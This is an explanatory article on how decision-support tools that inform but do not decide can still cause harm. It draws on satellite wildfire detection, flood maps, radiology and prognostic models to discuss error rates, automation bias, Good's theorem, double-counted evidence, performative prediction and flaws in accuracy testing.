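# Can decision-support AI that informs but does not decide cause harm?

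## What does it mean for a tool to inform and not decide, and why is that thought safe?

A decision-support tool is a computer system that gives a person information, a score or advice and leaves the choice and the action to that person. Examples include a classifier that marks burnt or cleared land in satellite images, a model that scores a medical scan, and a warning system that texts a forester about a hot spot. Makers often call these tools low-risk because a human decides. NHS England and the World Health Organization take a similar view, endorsing AI that supports a clinician's decision over AI that replaces the clinician, as Lawton, Porter and Habli report in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (2025). This reasoning is sound in many cases, but it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss until one follows an output to the person who acts on it.

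### From satellite to fire crew

On 14 March 2025, during a wildfire outbreak on the Great Plains, software found a patch of unusual heat in satellite data for Oklahoma County. CIMSS's *Wildfire Alert* (2025), an online record from a satellite-meteorology institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the time (18:31 UTC, early afternoon in Oklahoma), the coordinates, a heat output of 11.44 megawatts and the label "Possible Wildfire".

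The software is part of the Next Generation Fire System, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built with the institute. It uses weather satellites that stay above the Americas and send a new image every one to five minutes, at a resolution of about two kilometres. Its algorithms combine visible and infrared measurements with measures of how heat varies across space and time. According to NOAA (2025), they are meant to detect fires as a human expert would from the same imagery. Up to this point, the only people who have chosen anything are the developers, who decided in advance what would count as a fire.

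People make the next decisions. In June 2024, Baring, Hatchett and colleagues tested the intended chain in seven simulations of real fires, with four National Weather Service meteorologists and five state land managers (*Fire Weather Testbed Evaluations #002–004*, 2025). The meteorologist decided first, comparing each detection with the underlying infrared image and texting a land manager only if the fire looked real. The land manager then decided how to respond, using simulated reports from firefighters at the scene. One land manager wanted the county ranger, not the operations centre, to confirm that there was a fire on the ground. The last decision was whether to warn the public, and the land managers had the authority to make it.

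Operational use has been similar. The International Association of Wildland Fire (IAWF) describes a fire in Harper County, Oklahoma, where a meteorologist's hot-spot notice prompted the dispatch of crews. A spread model then projected that the fire might burn about 6,000 hectares in eight hours.

Some alerts pass through fewer people before someone acts on them. According to UW–Madison's *Early success of AI-powered fire detection system is winning fans*, alerts also go straight to an online dashboard shared by forecasters, dispatchers and first responders, so a dispatcher may act before any meteorologist has looked. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that goes further. Eight small satellites would each carry a neural network that classifies images on board and sends the fire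 service a text alert of about 5 kilobytes. The 20-megabyte image would be queued to be sent last, so the fire service would still decide, but with only the text alert to go on.

### Where informing shades into deciding

The usual way to describe such divisions of labour comes from human-factors research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens asked in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. They distinguished four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. In the Oklahoma system, the satellite acquires the information and the algorithm analyses it, both with almost no human help, while people decide what to do and carry it out. In general, a decision-support tool automates the first two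 functions heavily, may partly automate the third, and leaves the fourth to people.

Decision-support tools vary widely in how much of the selecting they do. Lawton and colleagues describe a range in medicine from tools that lay out relevant information, through tools that compute a risk score, to tools that recommend a particular treatment. All of these are called decision support, but a tool that recommends a treatment has already selected one, even if the clinician can turn it down. Regulators of medical software grade products partly by how far they steer the decision in this way.

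A tool that flags cases also selects among them, though less obviously. It separates the cases someone will look at from those that probably no one will. A meteorologist in the NOAA test described concentrating on one area where cloud and dust made detection hard, and letting the system cover the rest. There, the algorithm in effect decided which places deserved a human look. That may well have been a sensible use of scarce attention, but "the human decides" describes it only loosely.

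A ranked list adds an order of priority. Less than two hours after the first Oklahoma County alert, the same system issued another, which CIMSS's *Wildfire Notification* (2025) puts at 80.94 megawatts, about seven times the heat of the first. A list ordered by heat would put the second alert on top, although a small fire upwind of a town can matter more than a large one in open country. Meteorologists in the NOAA test complained that the most pressing alerts were not necessarily at the top of the list. The order hardly matters on a quiet day, when somebody will get to the bottom of the list, but during an outbreak it can determine which fire gets attention first. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for this by counting even a computer that merely offers a full set of alternatives as the second of their ten levels of automation, just above no computer assistance at all.

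*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction by how much the person can influence the result, using a route planner as an example. If the planner presents a single route, the driver can only accept it or stop the process. If it presents several, the driver's preference determines the outcome. If driver and planner go back and forth about when to leave and where to stop, the driver shapes the whole plan. A meteorologist who can only pass on a detection or withhold it is in much the same position as the driver who is offered one route.

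These scales classify systems but do not predict how well people will perform with them. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people working with complex process controls, Jamieson and Skraaning found human-factors models of little use for predicting that performance. A buyer can learn from a tool's place on the scale who is supposed to do what, but has to observe people using the tool to learn how well they perform with it.

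### How a tool can be wrong, and how people can take it wrongly

To define some basic terms, suppose a fire detector examines 10,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a fire. Prevalence, the share of all cases that contain the target, is then 1%. If the detector flags 90 of the 100 tiles with fire, its sensitivity, the share of cases with the target that it flags, is 90%. If it leaves 9,801 of the 9,900 tiles without fire unflagged, its specificity, the share of cases without the target that it leaves unflagged, is 99%. The other 99 are false alarms, so only 90 of its 189 flags are correct. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that contain the target, is therefore about 48%.

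The three other quantities fix precision:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If fires become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, precision falls to about 8%, even though the detector is as good as before. About eleven out of twelve alerts now send someone where there is no fire. A dispatcher who has heard only that the tool is "99% specific" would not expect so many false alarms.

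All these figures depend on reference data, the observations that the tester takes as true, such as fires that crews have confirmed on the ground. The figures also describe performance only under the conditions of the test. A detector tested over pine forest may do worse over dry grassland. Such a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

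A misreport is an output that is false about the world, or a false statement of how reliable the tool is. A fire alert triggered by sunlight reflecting off a steel roof is a misreport. OroraTech, a satellite fire detection company, lists such reflections among the common false positives. It also attaches a "fire confidence" score to its detections. If crews found fires behind only half of the alerts that such a score rated at 90%, the score would be a misreport too, even on the alerts that were correct.

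People misread an output when it is correct but they draw a conclusion from it that it doesn't support. The Oklahoma alert gives coordinates to six decimal places, or about ten centimetres on the ground, but the imagery behind it has a resolution of about two kilometres. A crew that drove to the exact point, saw nothing and went home would have misread a correct alert.

Misreports and misreadings mostly cause indirect harm, which comes from a decision someone makes on wrong or misunderstood information, not from the device itself. If a satellite reports a fire where there is none, the nearest free engine may drive out to look, and people on the other side of the county may be harmed if a real fire starts there while it is away. One land manager in the NOAA test spoke of a "wild goose chase" that no agency can afford, and pointed out that the trip itself puts crews at risk. A missed or misplaced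 fire causes harm through delay, because the fire has time to grow. Safety engineers call the dangerous state that comes before the harm a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues identify two hazards for their satellites in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The first is that the emergency services miss a fire, and the second is that they go to a false one.

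### Why the human seems to make it safe

A system has a human in the loop when a person must review its output before anyone acts on it. Chiodo and colleagues note that people often cite this as a safeguard. There are good reasons for doing so.

The person usually knows things that the tool does not take into account. CIMSS's *The Bear Fire in California and NGFS detection* compares two hot spots. One was absent from a second satellite's imagery, which suggested a reflection off solar panels, while the other appeared in both satellites' imagery and was a fire. Anyone with access to both sets of images could make that check in moments, and a land manager can also use emergency calls and mountaintop cameras, or send a ranger by truck.

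The person can also reject an alert, and nothing happens in response to it until someone sends the text or dispatches the engine. Chiodo and colleagues adopt four requirements for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. An experienced meteorologist looking at the infrared image plausibly meets all four.

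Another argument for safety is that people have a reason to check decisions they must answer for. In the study by Lawton and colleagues, the clinicians and the actors who played their patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable, whatever the AI had advised. But being liable does not give clinicians the means to catch errors. Lawton and colleagues also warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for faults that others built into the system.

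The last reason, probably the strongest, is that without the tool the same person would still decide, but with less information. Lawton and colleagues observe that medicine now produces more data than any practitioner can reasonably consider. One meteorologist in the NOAA test thought the fire system would be extremely helpful on days when the weather was worse than expected and the office had not scheduled enough people to watch for hot spots. Some upcoming systems will also show people what they could not otherwise have seen from orbit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New FireSat satellites promise faster wildfire detection over California and beyond* (2026), a new constellation is meant to detect fires about 16 feet across, while three existing NOAA satellites can only place a fire within a 1,230-foot square.

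### Compared with what?

Whether a tool does harm depends on what the same people would have decided without it. A detector that raises false alarms may still be an improvement if the alternative raises more of them or reports fires an hour later. Hawkins and colleagues use this comparison in their requirements, which allow no more false alerts than the existing satellite service produces, a figure they put at an average of 52 a month.

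There is some evidence of this kind for the Oklahoma system. When NOAA announced in December 2026 that the system now runs around the clock, it cited state officials who said the system detected 12 fires before any other source did during the 2025 outbreak. It also cited a preliminary analysis that put the likely savings in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is the right comparison, and if the figure is even roughly correct, the benefit is large relative to the development cost of about $3 million. But this evidence comes from the agency that built the system, and the announcement gives no number for false alarms that crews responded to or fires that the system missed.

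The answer will also differ from place to place. One land manager said that satellite detections in their state compete with 54 million mobile phones and a network of cameras, which leaves little for the system to add. It can add much more in a remote county, where there are few people to phone in a report.

The tool also changes how people work. The meteorologist who let the system cover most of the map would presumably have watched more of it without the system. A fair assessment therefore compares how the whole office runs with the tool, including whatever its staff have stopped doing, with how it would run without it. Simply adding the tool's detections to what people used to find would ignore this change in their work.

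### What the argument needs

A human decision-maker can make the tool harmless only if its output and any claims about its reliability, from the tool or its maker, are true. The claims about reliability may matter more. A dispatcher can work with alerts that are wrong half the time if she knows their error rate, because she will send a ranger to check before she sends three engines. But if she believes that nine in ten alerts are real, she will send the engines immediately.

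She also has to understand what she is given. "Possible Wildfire" may mean an escaped blaze or a farmer's burning brush pile. A land manager in the NOAA test noted that people in the American Southeast routinely burn leaves and debris, and that a large enough brush pile will certainly set off a detection. Baring and colleagues recognise that users without expertise in satellite analysis are especially likely to misinterpret what they see. These users may also be the ones who read the dashboard directly.

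Finally, the reviewer must be able to notice when the output is wrong. This condition matters most, because no tool is always right. Hawkins and colleagues require their system to identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites image, so a system that only just met the requirement would miss one in twenty, and a missed fire produces no alert to review. When there is an alert, the fire service at first has only the text and would need another source to check it against. Even a reviewer who has the evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, or to stop looking when it reports nothing. It leads to errors of commission (acting on a wrong output) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the tool did not flag it).

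Users' confidence in a tool is poor evidence that they can catch its mistakes. After a week of simulations, all nine participants in the NOAA test agreed that they had confidence in the system's output and found it more reliable and trustworthy than existing satellite tools. But the simulations contained no false detections, so the participants had no chance to catch one.

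## Can more information make a careful decision-maker worse off?

Someone who decides with the help of a tool has everything she would have had without it, plus the tool's output. Since she can ignore the output, it seems she can only gain. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if evidence is free, and a person weighs it correctly before she chooses, she cannot expect to do worse than she would have without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the idea earlier, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

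The theorem supports the view that a tool which only informs is harmless, but only where its assumptions hold.

### Why free evidence should not hurt

Suppose a town expects a flood to reach a tenth of its blocks, but nobody knows which ones. Protecting a block costs 1 unit whether or not it floods, and prevents a loss of 20 if it does. Protecting every block therefore costs 1.00 per block, while protecting none costs an average of 2.00, because a tenth of the blocks lose 20 each. With no other information, the town should protect every block. More generally, it should protect any block with a flood risk above 5%, because at 5% the expected loss equals the cost of protection.

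The town then receives a free map that flags the blocks likely to flood, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The map flags 18.5% of all blocks: 9.5% that will flood and 9% that will stay dry. The table gives the cost of each choice, averaged over every block in town.

| | Flagged blocks | Unflagged blocks | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.00 |
| Leave | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

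Without the map, the town has to pick one row for all its blocks, and the lower total is 1.00. With the map, it can pick the lower entry in each column. It protects the flagged blocks and leaves the others unprotected, for a total of 0.185 + 0.10 = 0.285.

Good's proof is a general version of this table. Let A stand for an act, S for a state of the world, E for a possible result of looking, P for probability and U for utility, which measures how good an outcome is. A person who chooses now can expect at best

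max over A of Σ_S P(S) × U(A, S)

and a person who looks first can expect

Σ_E P(E) × [max over A of Σ_S P(S | E) × U(A, S)].

The theorem is that the lower expression is never smaller than the upper one. She could look and then perform the act that was best without looking, whatever she finds. On average, this is worth exactly as much as choosing now, because P(S) is the average of P(S | E) over all the results E. But after looking she can also switch to a better act, and she gains whenever some result gives her reason to. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) makes the same argument with a grid of utilities. Adding up the largest number in each column never gives less than the largest row total.

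Good assumed that the decision-maker learns the evidence for certain, but someone looking at a blurry image may remain unsure of what she has seen. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for a person who adjusts her probabilities to match that uncertainty, so vague evidence alone does not invalidate the theorem.

### What the theorem assumes

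The probabilities in the formula are the decision-maker's own, so the theorem guarantees only that she will not *expect* to lose. If she has the wrong error rates for the map, her actual losses can be far from what she expects, so the theorem protects her in practice only if those rates are correct.

She also has to combine the new evidence correctly with what she already knows, which means, for example, not counting the same evidence twice. And the evidence has to be free, in practice requiring neither money nor attention. The flood map saves 0.715 units per block, so it would still be worth having if the effort of reading it were equivalent to losing half a unit per block. A duty officer who spends the night reading alerts about burning brush piles may not be better off overall.

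Another assumption is that she can ignore what she learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious decision-maker who judges each option by its worst plausible expected value. Free information can hurt her if she cannot stick with what she would have done without it. An agency puts its staff in that situation when it adopts a rule such as "protect only the flagged blocks".

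Finally, the theorem assumes that the report does not change the outcomes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the known exceptions to the theorem, several of which violate this assumption. Seidenfeld showed that the theorem can fail when the person's own acts affect how likely the states are, and Hirshleifer showed that other people's responses to the information can leave everyone worse off. If insurers also read the flood map and refuse to cover the flagged blocks, homeowners can no longer share the risk, even though the map is accurate.

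Because of such cases, Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* holds that, under a broad and well-understood range of conditions, getting information before deciding is at least as good as deciding without it. Both can be right, so it matters whether a particular tool's users meet those conditions.

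### The same map with a false figure

Suppose now that the map's true sensitivity is 50%, though its maker still advertises 95%. The maker may believe the 95% figure because it tested the map on a river plain, but it sold the map to a town where the water comes up through the drains. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

The map now flags 14% of blocks and misses half of those that will flood. A town that trusts the advertised figure protects the flagged blocks and leaves the others unprotected. It pays 0.14 for protection and loses 1.00 to the flood, a total of 1.14. Without the map, it would have paid 1.00.

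Telling the town the true figure removes the harm. The unflagged blocks make up 86% of the town, and 5% of all blocks are both unflagged and about to flood, so the risk in an unflagged block is 5 ÷ 86, or 5.8%, which is above the 5% threshold. An informed town therefore protects the unflagged blocks too, pays 1.00 per block, and loses nothing by having the map. The map makes the same errors in both cases, so the extra 0.14 per block comes entirely from believing the false figure.

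How far can the figure be off before trusting it does harm? If the true sensitivity is s, a trusting town pays

0.1s + 0.09 + 2(1 − s) = 2.09 − 1.9s

per block, which equals 1.00 when s is about 57%. This is also the sensitivity at which the flood risk in unflagged blocks reaches 5%. At a true sensitivity of 80%, the trusting town pays 0.57. That is twice what the advertised figure led it to expect, but still much better than having no map, and the town would have made the same choices if it had known the truth. Overstating the sensitivity raises the town's costs only when the truth would have changed its decision.

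It matters much less here if the map's specificity is overstated. If the map had its advertised sensitivity but flagged half of the dry blocks instead of a tenth, the town would pay 0.645, which is wasteful but still better than having no map. Without the map, the town would have protected every block, so the map can only hurt by leading the town to leave blocks unprotected that then flood.

In a drier town, where 2% of blocks flood, the opposite is true. Without a map, the town would protect nothing and lose 0.40 per block. A map with the advertised figures would lower its cost to 0.137. But if the true specificity were 50%, a town that trusted the map would spend so much responding to false alarms that its cost would rise to 0.529. Anyone checking a tool's error rates should therefore first find out what its users would do without it, because that determines which error rate can hurt them.

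### Net benefit

Statisticians usually judge a predictive model by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks real cases above non-cases. It is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the event happens. Neither discrimination nor calibration reflects how serious the consequences of errors are.

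*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these results which model to use, or whether to use either.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed starting from the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which a person would act. The threshold reflects how she weighs a false alarm against a missed case. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the profit P of acting on a real case and the loss L of acting on a non-case. She should act when the probability is above L ÷ (L + P). In the flood town, P is 19 (the 20 averted minus the cost of protection) and L is 1, so the threshold is again 5%.

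Net benefit then puts both kinds of result on one scale. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability, 5 to 95 or 1/19 in the flood town.

| What the town does | Net benefit | Cost per block |
|---|---|---|
| Protects nothing | 0 | 2.00 |
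| Protects everything | 0.053 | 1.00 |
| Follows the map, true sensitivity 95% | 0.090 | 0.285 |
| Follows the map, true sensitivity 50% | 0.045 | 1.14 |

A net benefit of 0.090 is equivalent to protecting, in every thousand blocks, 90 that would have flooded and none that would have stayed dry. The less sensitive map has a net benefit above zero, so following it is better than doing nothing, but it is worse than protecting every block, which is what the town would have done otherwise.

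The threshold depends on the user. Suppose that in a neighbouring town with the same flood risk, protecting a block costs 4 units instead of 1. Its threshold is 20%, so without a map it protects nothing, at an average cost of 2.00 per block. Following the less sensitive map reduces that cost to 1.56. The same map, sold with the same false figure, harms one town and helps the other, so a maker who doesn't know its users' costs can't promise that the map is harmless. Errors in sensitivity and specificity also affect the net benefit calculated from them. A town that used the advertised figures would get 0.090 and buy the map.

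### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who knows an AI tool's true error rates can still go wrong if she combines its output incorrectly with her own judgment. Suppose a doctor knows that 10% of patients like hers have pneumonia, and sees a shadow on an X-ray that is four times as common in patients who have it. The odds of pneumonia go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. An AI tool then flags the same X-ray, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If she treats the flag as a separate finding, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:9, or 64%. But if the tool was responding to the same shadow, the flag adds no new information and the probability is still about 31%.

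Radiologists appear to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Alongside the X-rays, the radiologists saw an AI tool's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

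The tool on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the tool had not used, did improve their accuracy. Reading with the tool took only about 4% longer, so attention was not the main problem.

The average effect was small because gains in some cases nearly cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the tool when it was confident that nothing was wrong, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. People who weighed the evidence correctly would not show such a loss because, by Good's reasoning, even an uninformative output should not lower their accuracy.

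To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the tool = b × (weight of the tool's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A person who updates correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and allows for any overlap between the tool's evidence and what she has already seen. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the tool's evidence too little weight. They also ignored the overlap, treating that evidence as if it were independent of their own reading.

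Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who only gives the tool too little weight is never worse off for seeing it, because her belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the tool's information and her own can do harm, because it can move her belief in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist's own reading puts the probability at 60%, and the tool gives 30%. Because 30% is three times the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises her estimate. But the tool's figure is based on the same image that led her to 60%, so if the tool is good, its lower figure is probably a reason to lower hers. If she made this mistake and gave the tool's figure full weight, she would end at 85%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends at about 67%, which is a smaller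 error but still higher than her original estimate.

The researchers estimated that in 22.5% of the assessments, the evidence pointed one way when treated as independent and the opposite way when weighed correctly. In those cases the tool made the radiologists less accurate, as the model predicts.

The finding that the tool did not help on average is better supported than this explanation for it. The researchers had not registered the model in advance, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the tool works. Training might correct either problem, since the participants had only instructions and fifty example cases to learn from.

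The same overlap exists in fire detection. The meteorologists in NOAA's test checked each detection against the infrared image that the algorithm had used. This can reveal that the algorithm misjudged the image, but a reflection that looks like a fire in the image may well fool both the algorithm and the meteorologist. A meteorologist's agreement with the algorithm should therefore count for less than confirmation from a second satellite or a phone call from someone who can see smoke.

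### Predictions that change what they predict

Detecting a grass fire by satellite does not change whether the grass is burning at that moment, but a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because people can act on it first. If a projection that a fire would burn 6,000 hectares, like the one for Harper County, led crews to stop the fire at 500, the projection would look badly wrong even though it had been useful. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures.

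Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this a mathematical form. Ordinarily, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. If people act on the predictions, the source itself changes with the model, so the developer has to consider D(h), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use model h. The average error of h on that distribution is its performative risk:

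performative risk of h = average of loss(h(x), y), for cases x and outcomes y drawn from D(h)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The best forecaster must consider how the coin would land without the forecast and how the forecast will change its bias. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the effect as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

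A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that its own use produces. Fresh data will keep confirming such a model even if a different model would have led to data that were easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which methods that look for a stable model end up with the one that has the highest performative risk, which is a model's expected error on the data its use produces.

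Even a low performative risk means only that predictions match outcomes. It does not mean that the outcomes are good.

### When harm makes a model look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how far apart these can be. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited.

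To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 500 have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (all treated) | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.60 |
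| After (only slow-growing treated) | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0.71 |

Because this model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 300 of the 500 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 300 of the 500 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so both measures were 60%. Afterwards they were 75% (300 of 400 survivors) and 67% (400 of 600 who died). The AUC therefore rose from 0.60 to 0.71, meaning that the model separated survivors from non-survivors better, even though 100 more patients died within six months.

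The reverse also happens. Suppose a clinic that has treated nobody starts treating the patients a model puts at high risk of a heart attack, and the treatment halves their risk from 40% to 20%. If there are 500 of these patients, and 500 low-risk patients whose risk stays at 10%, the clinic prevents 100 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the first.

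Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature that the model uses each have two values. The clinic used to treat everybody or nobody, now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and sees the same mix of patients as before. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that it harms. In this setting, it is enough to know the old policy, the new policy and the direction in which the AUC moved:

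| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with the best outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat those with the best outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at highest risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat those at highest risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The worrying case is an effective treatment reserved for patients with a good outlook. Hospitals may do this when a treatment is scarce, as ventilators were in the pandemic, or when it is hard on the patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't show that those scores have harmed anyone. In their simulations, however, ordinary treatment effects were enough for a policy to cause harm while the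 AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1.

Checking calibration would have revealed a change, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But a beneficial policy also makes a model miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

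Retraining the model on the new data, the usual response to lost calibration, would make matters worse. The retrained model would predict 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would then be calibrated, and stable in Perdomo and colleagues' terms, and would keep the higher AUC, but it would continue to steer treatment away from the same people.

The 40% prediction was correct for patients who received radiotherapy, but the hospital misread it as evidence that radiotherapy was doing them little good. If the hospital had known the survival rates with and without treatment, it would have kept treating the fast-growing tumours and spared the other 500 patients the side effects. Measuring tumour growth would then have helped, as we would expect from Good's theorem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment option.

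To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it and compares how the two groups' patients fare. With the numbers above, 40% of the patients whose clinicians used the model would be alive after six months, compared with 50% of the others.

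## How do classifiers of satellite and other scientific data misreport?

The flood map did harm because its maker advertised a sensitivity of 95% when the true figure was 50%. A maker can publish such a wrong figure in good faith, because makers test classifiers against other data, which have faults of their own. Even when the figures are correct, a map can be less reliable than they suggest, especially when it shows something rare.

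### A map that is 98.9% accurate

Suppose loggers have cleared 10,000 hectares of a 1,000,000-hectare region. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity maps the clearings from satellite images.

| Hectares | Cleared on the ground | Not cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as cleared | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |
| Mapped as not cleared | 1,000 | 980,100 | 981,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

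The map classifies 989,100 hectares correctly, so its overall accuracy is 98.9%. But its precision is only 48% (9,000 of the 18,900 hectares it marks as cleared), the same as the fire detector's. A blank map showing no clearings would be right about 990,000 hectares and score slightly higher, at 99.0%, because overall accuracy mostly reflects how common the most common class is, here uncleared land.

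Adding up the mapped hectares will also overstate the cleared area by 89%. The total is correct only if the false alarms equal the misses, which here would take a specificity of about 99.9%. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, warn against counting pixels for this reason, and note that change is usually rare in a landscape. They also found that studies of land change routinely fail to assess the accuracy of the final map.

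Comparing two maps made in the same way does not cancel the error. If clearing falls by half the next year, to 5,000 hectares, the same classifier maps 4,500 hectares of real clearing and 9,950 hectares of false alarms. The mapped total falls from 18,900 to 14,450 hectares, a drop of 24%, when the true drop is 50%.

Classification errors also distort comparisons between places. If loggers clear 2% of the flat land and 0.5% of the steep land, clearing is four times as common on flat land. The classifier maps 2.8% of the flat land and 1.4% of the steep land as cleared, which makes clearing look only about twice as common on flat land.

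### Wrong or dated reference data

All of these calculations take the sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice, a tester has to estimate them from reference data. For land change, these data are usually labels that people assign after studying sharper images or visiting the site.

The labels used to check a classifier may be out of date. If they come from 2019 photographs and the satellite images are from 2021, land cleared in 2020 will count as a false alarm when the classifier correctly flags it. Labels may also be slightly out of place, which Olofsson and colleagues say can look like a classification error, particularly for small patches and rare classes. The people who assign labels also disagree, and Olofsson and colleagues cite a team that accepted a label as true only when five interpreters agreed on it. A field visit may reveal less than a dated image about when land was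 cleared.

Small errors in the reference labels can greatly distort a map's measured accuracy when the class is rare. Suppose 10,000 hectares of a one-million-hectare region have been cleared. Interpreters recognise every clearing but wrongly label 0.5% of the uncleared land as cleared, so they record 14,950 hectares of clearing. A perfect map would then appear to miss a third of the cleared land.

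Those errors make the classifier look worse than it is, but errors that the labels share with the classifier make it look better. If an interpreter labels the same image that the classifier uses, and a cloud shadow leads both to the same wrong answer, the tester counts the classifier as correct. The same kind of overlap misled the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, but here it distorts the published accuracy figure before any user has seen the tool.

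### Test samples too close to the training samples

Nearby pixels tend to look alike, so a classifier tested close to where it was trained can appear more accurate than it is elsewhere. Suppose a developer labels 50 pixels in each of 200 fields along a road and sets aside a random fifth of the pixels for testing. Nearly every test pixel then comes from a field that also supplied about 40 training pixels. A classifier that has learned the colour of those fields will do well on the test, whether or not it can recognise a clearing anywhere else. If it is right 98% of the time in those fields and 85% of the time elsewhere, the developer will publish an accuracy of 98%, which is 13 points too high for a buyer in the next valley.

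Setting aside whole fields makes the test harder, and setting aside a whole district makes it harder still. The right test depends on what the accuracy figure is for. Someone who wants to know how accurate one finished map is should check points drawn at random from the whole map, including places near the training fields, because those places are part of the map. Testing only on distant sites would understate that map's accuracy. But a buyer who plans to use the classifier in a new region needs the test on distant sites, and a random split of pixels from the old region cannot replace it.

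Olofsson and colleagues require a probability sample, in which every unit of the region has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Two hundred fields along a road don't meet this requirement, because land far from the road had no chance of selection, and splitting the fields at random afterwards doesn't give that land a chance.

### New regions, seasons and sensors

A classifier that does well on a properly run test can still misreport when conditions differ from those in the test data, a problem called distribution shift. In a dry season some trees drop their leaves, and bare canopy can resemble cleared ground. A replacement satellite may record slightly different colours from the previous one. A classifier may also mistake a farming practice, such as leaving fields fallow, for clearing if nobody follows that practice in the region where the classifier was developed.

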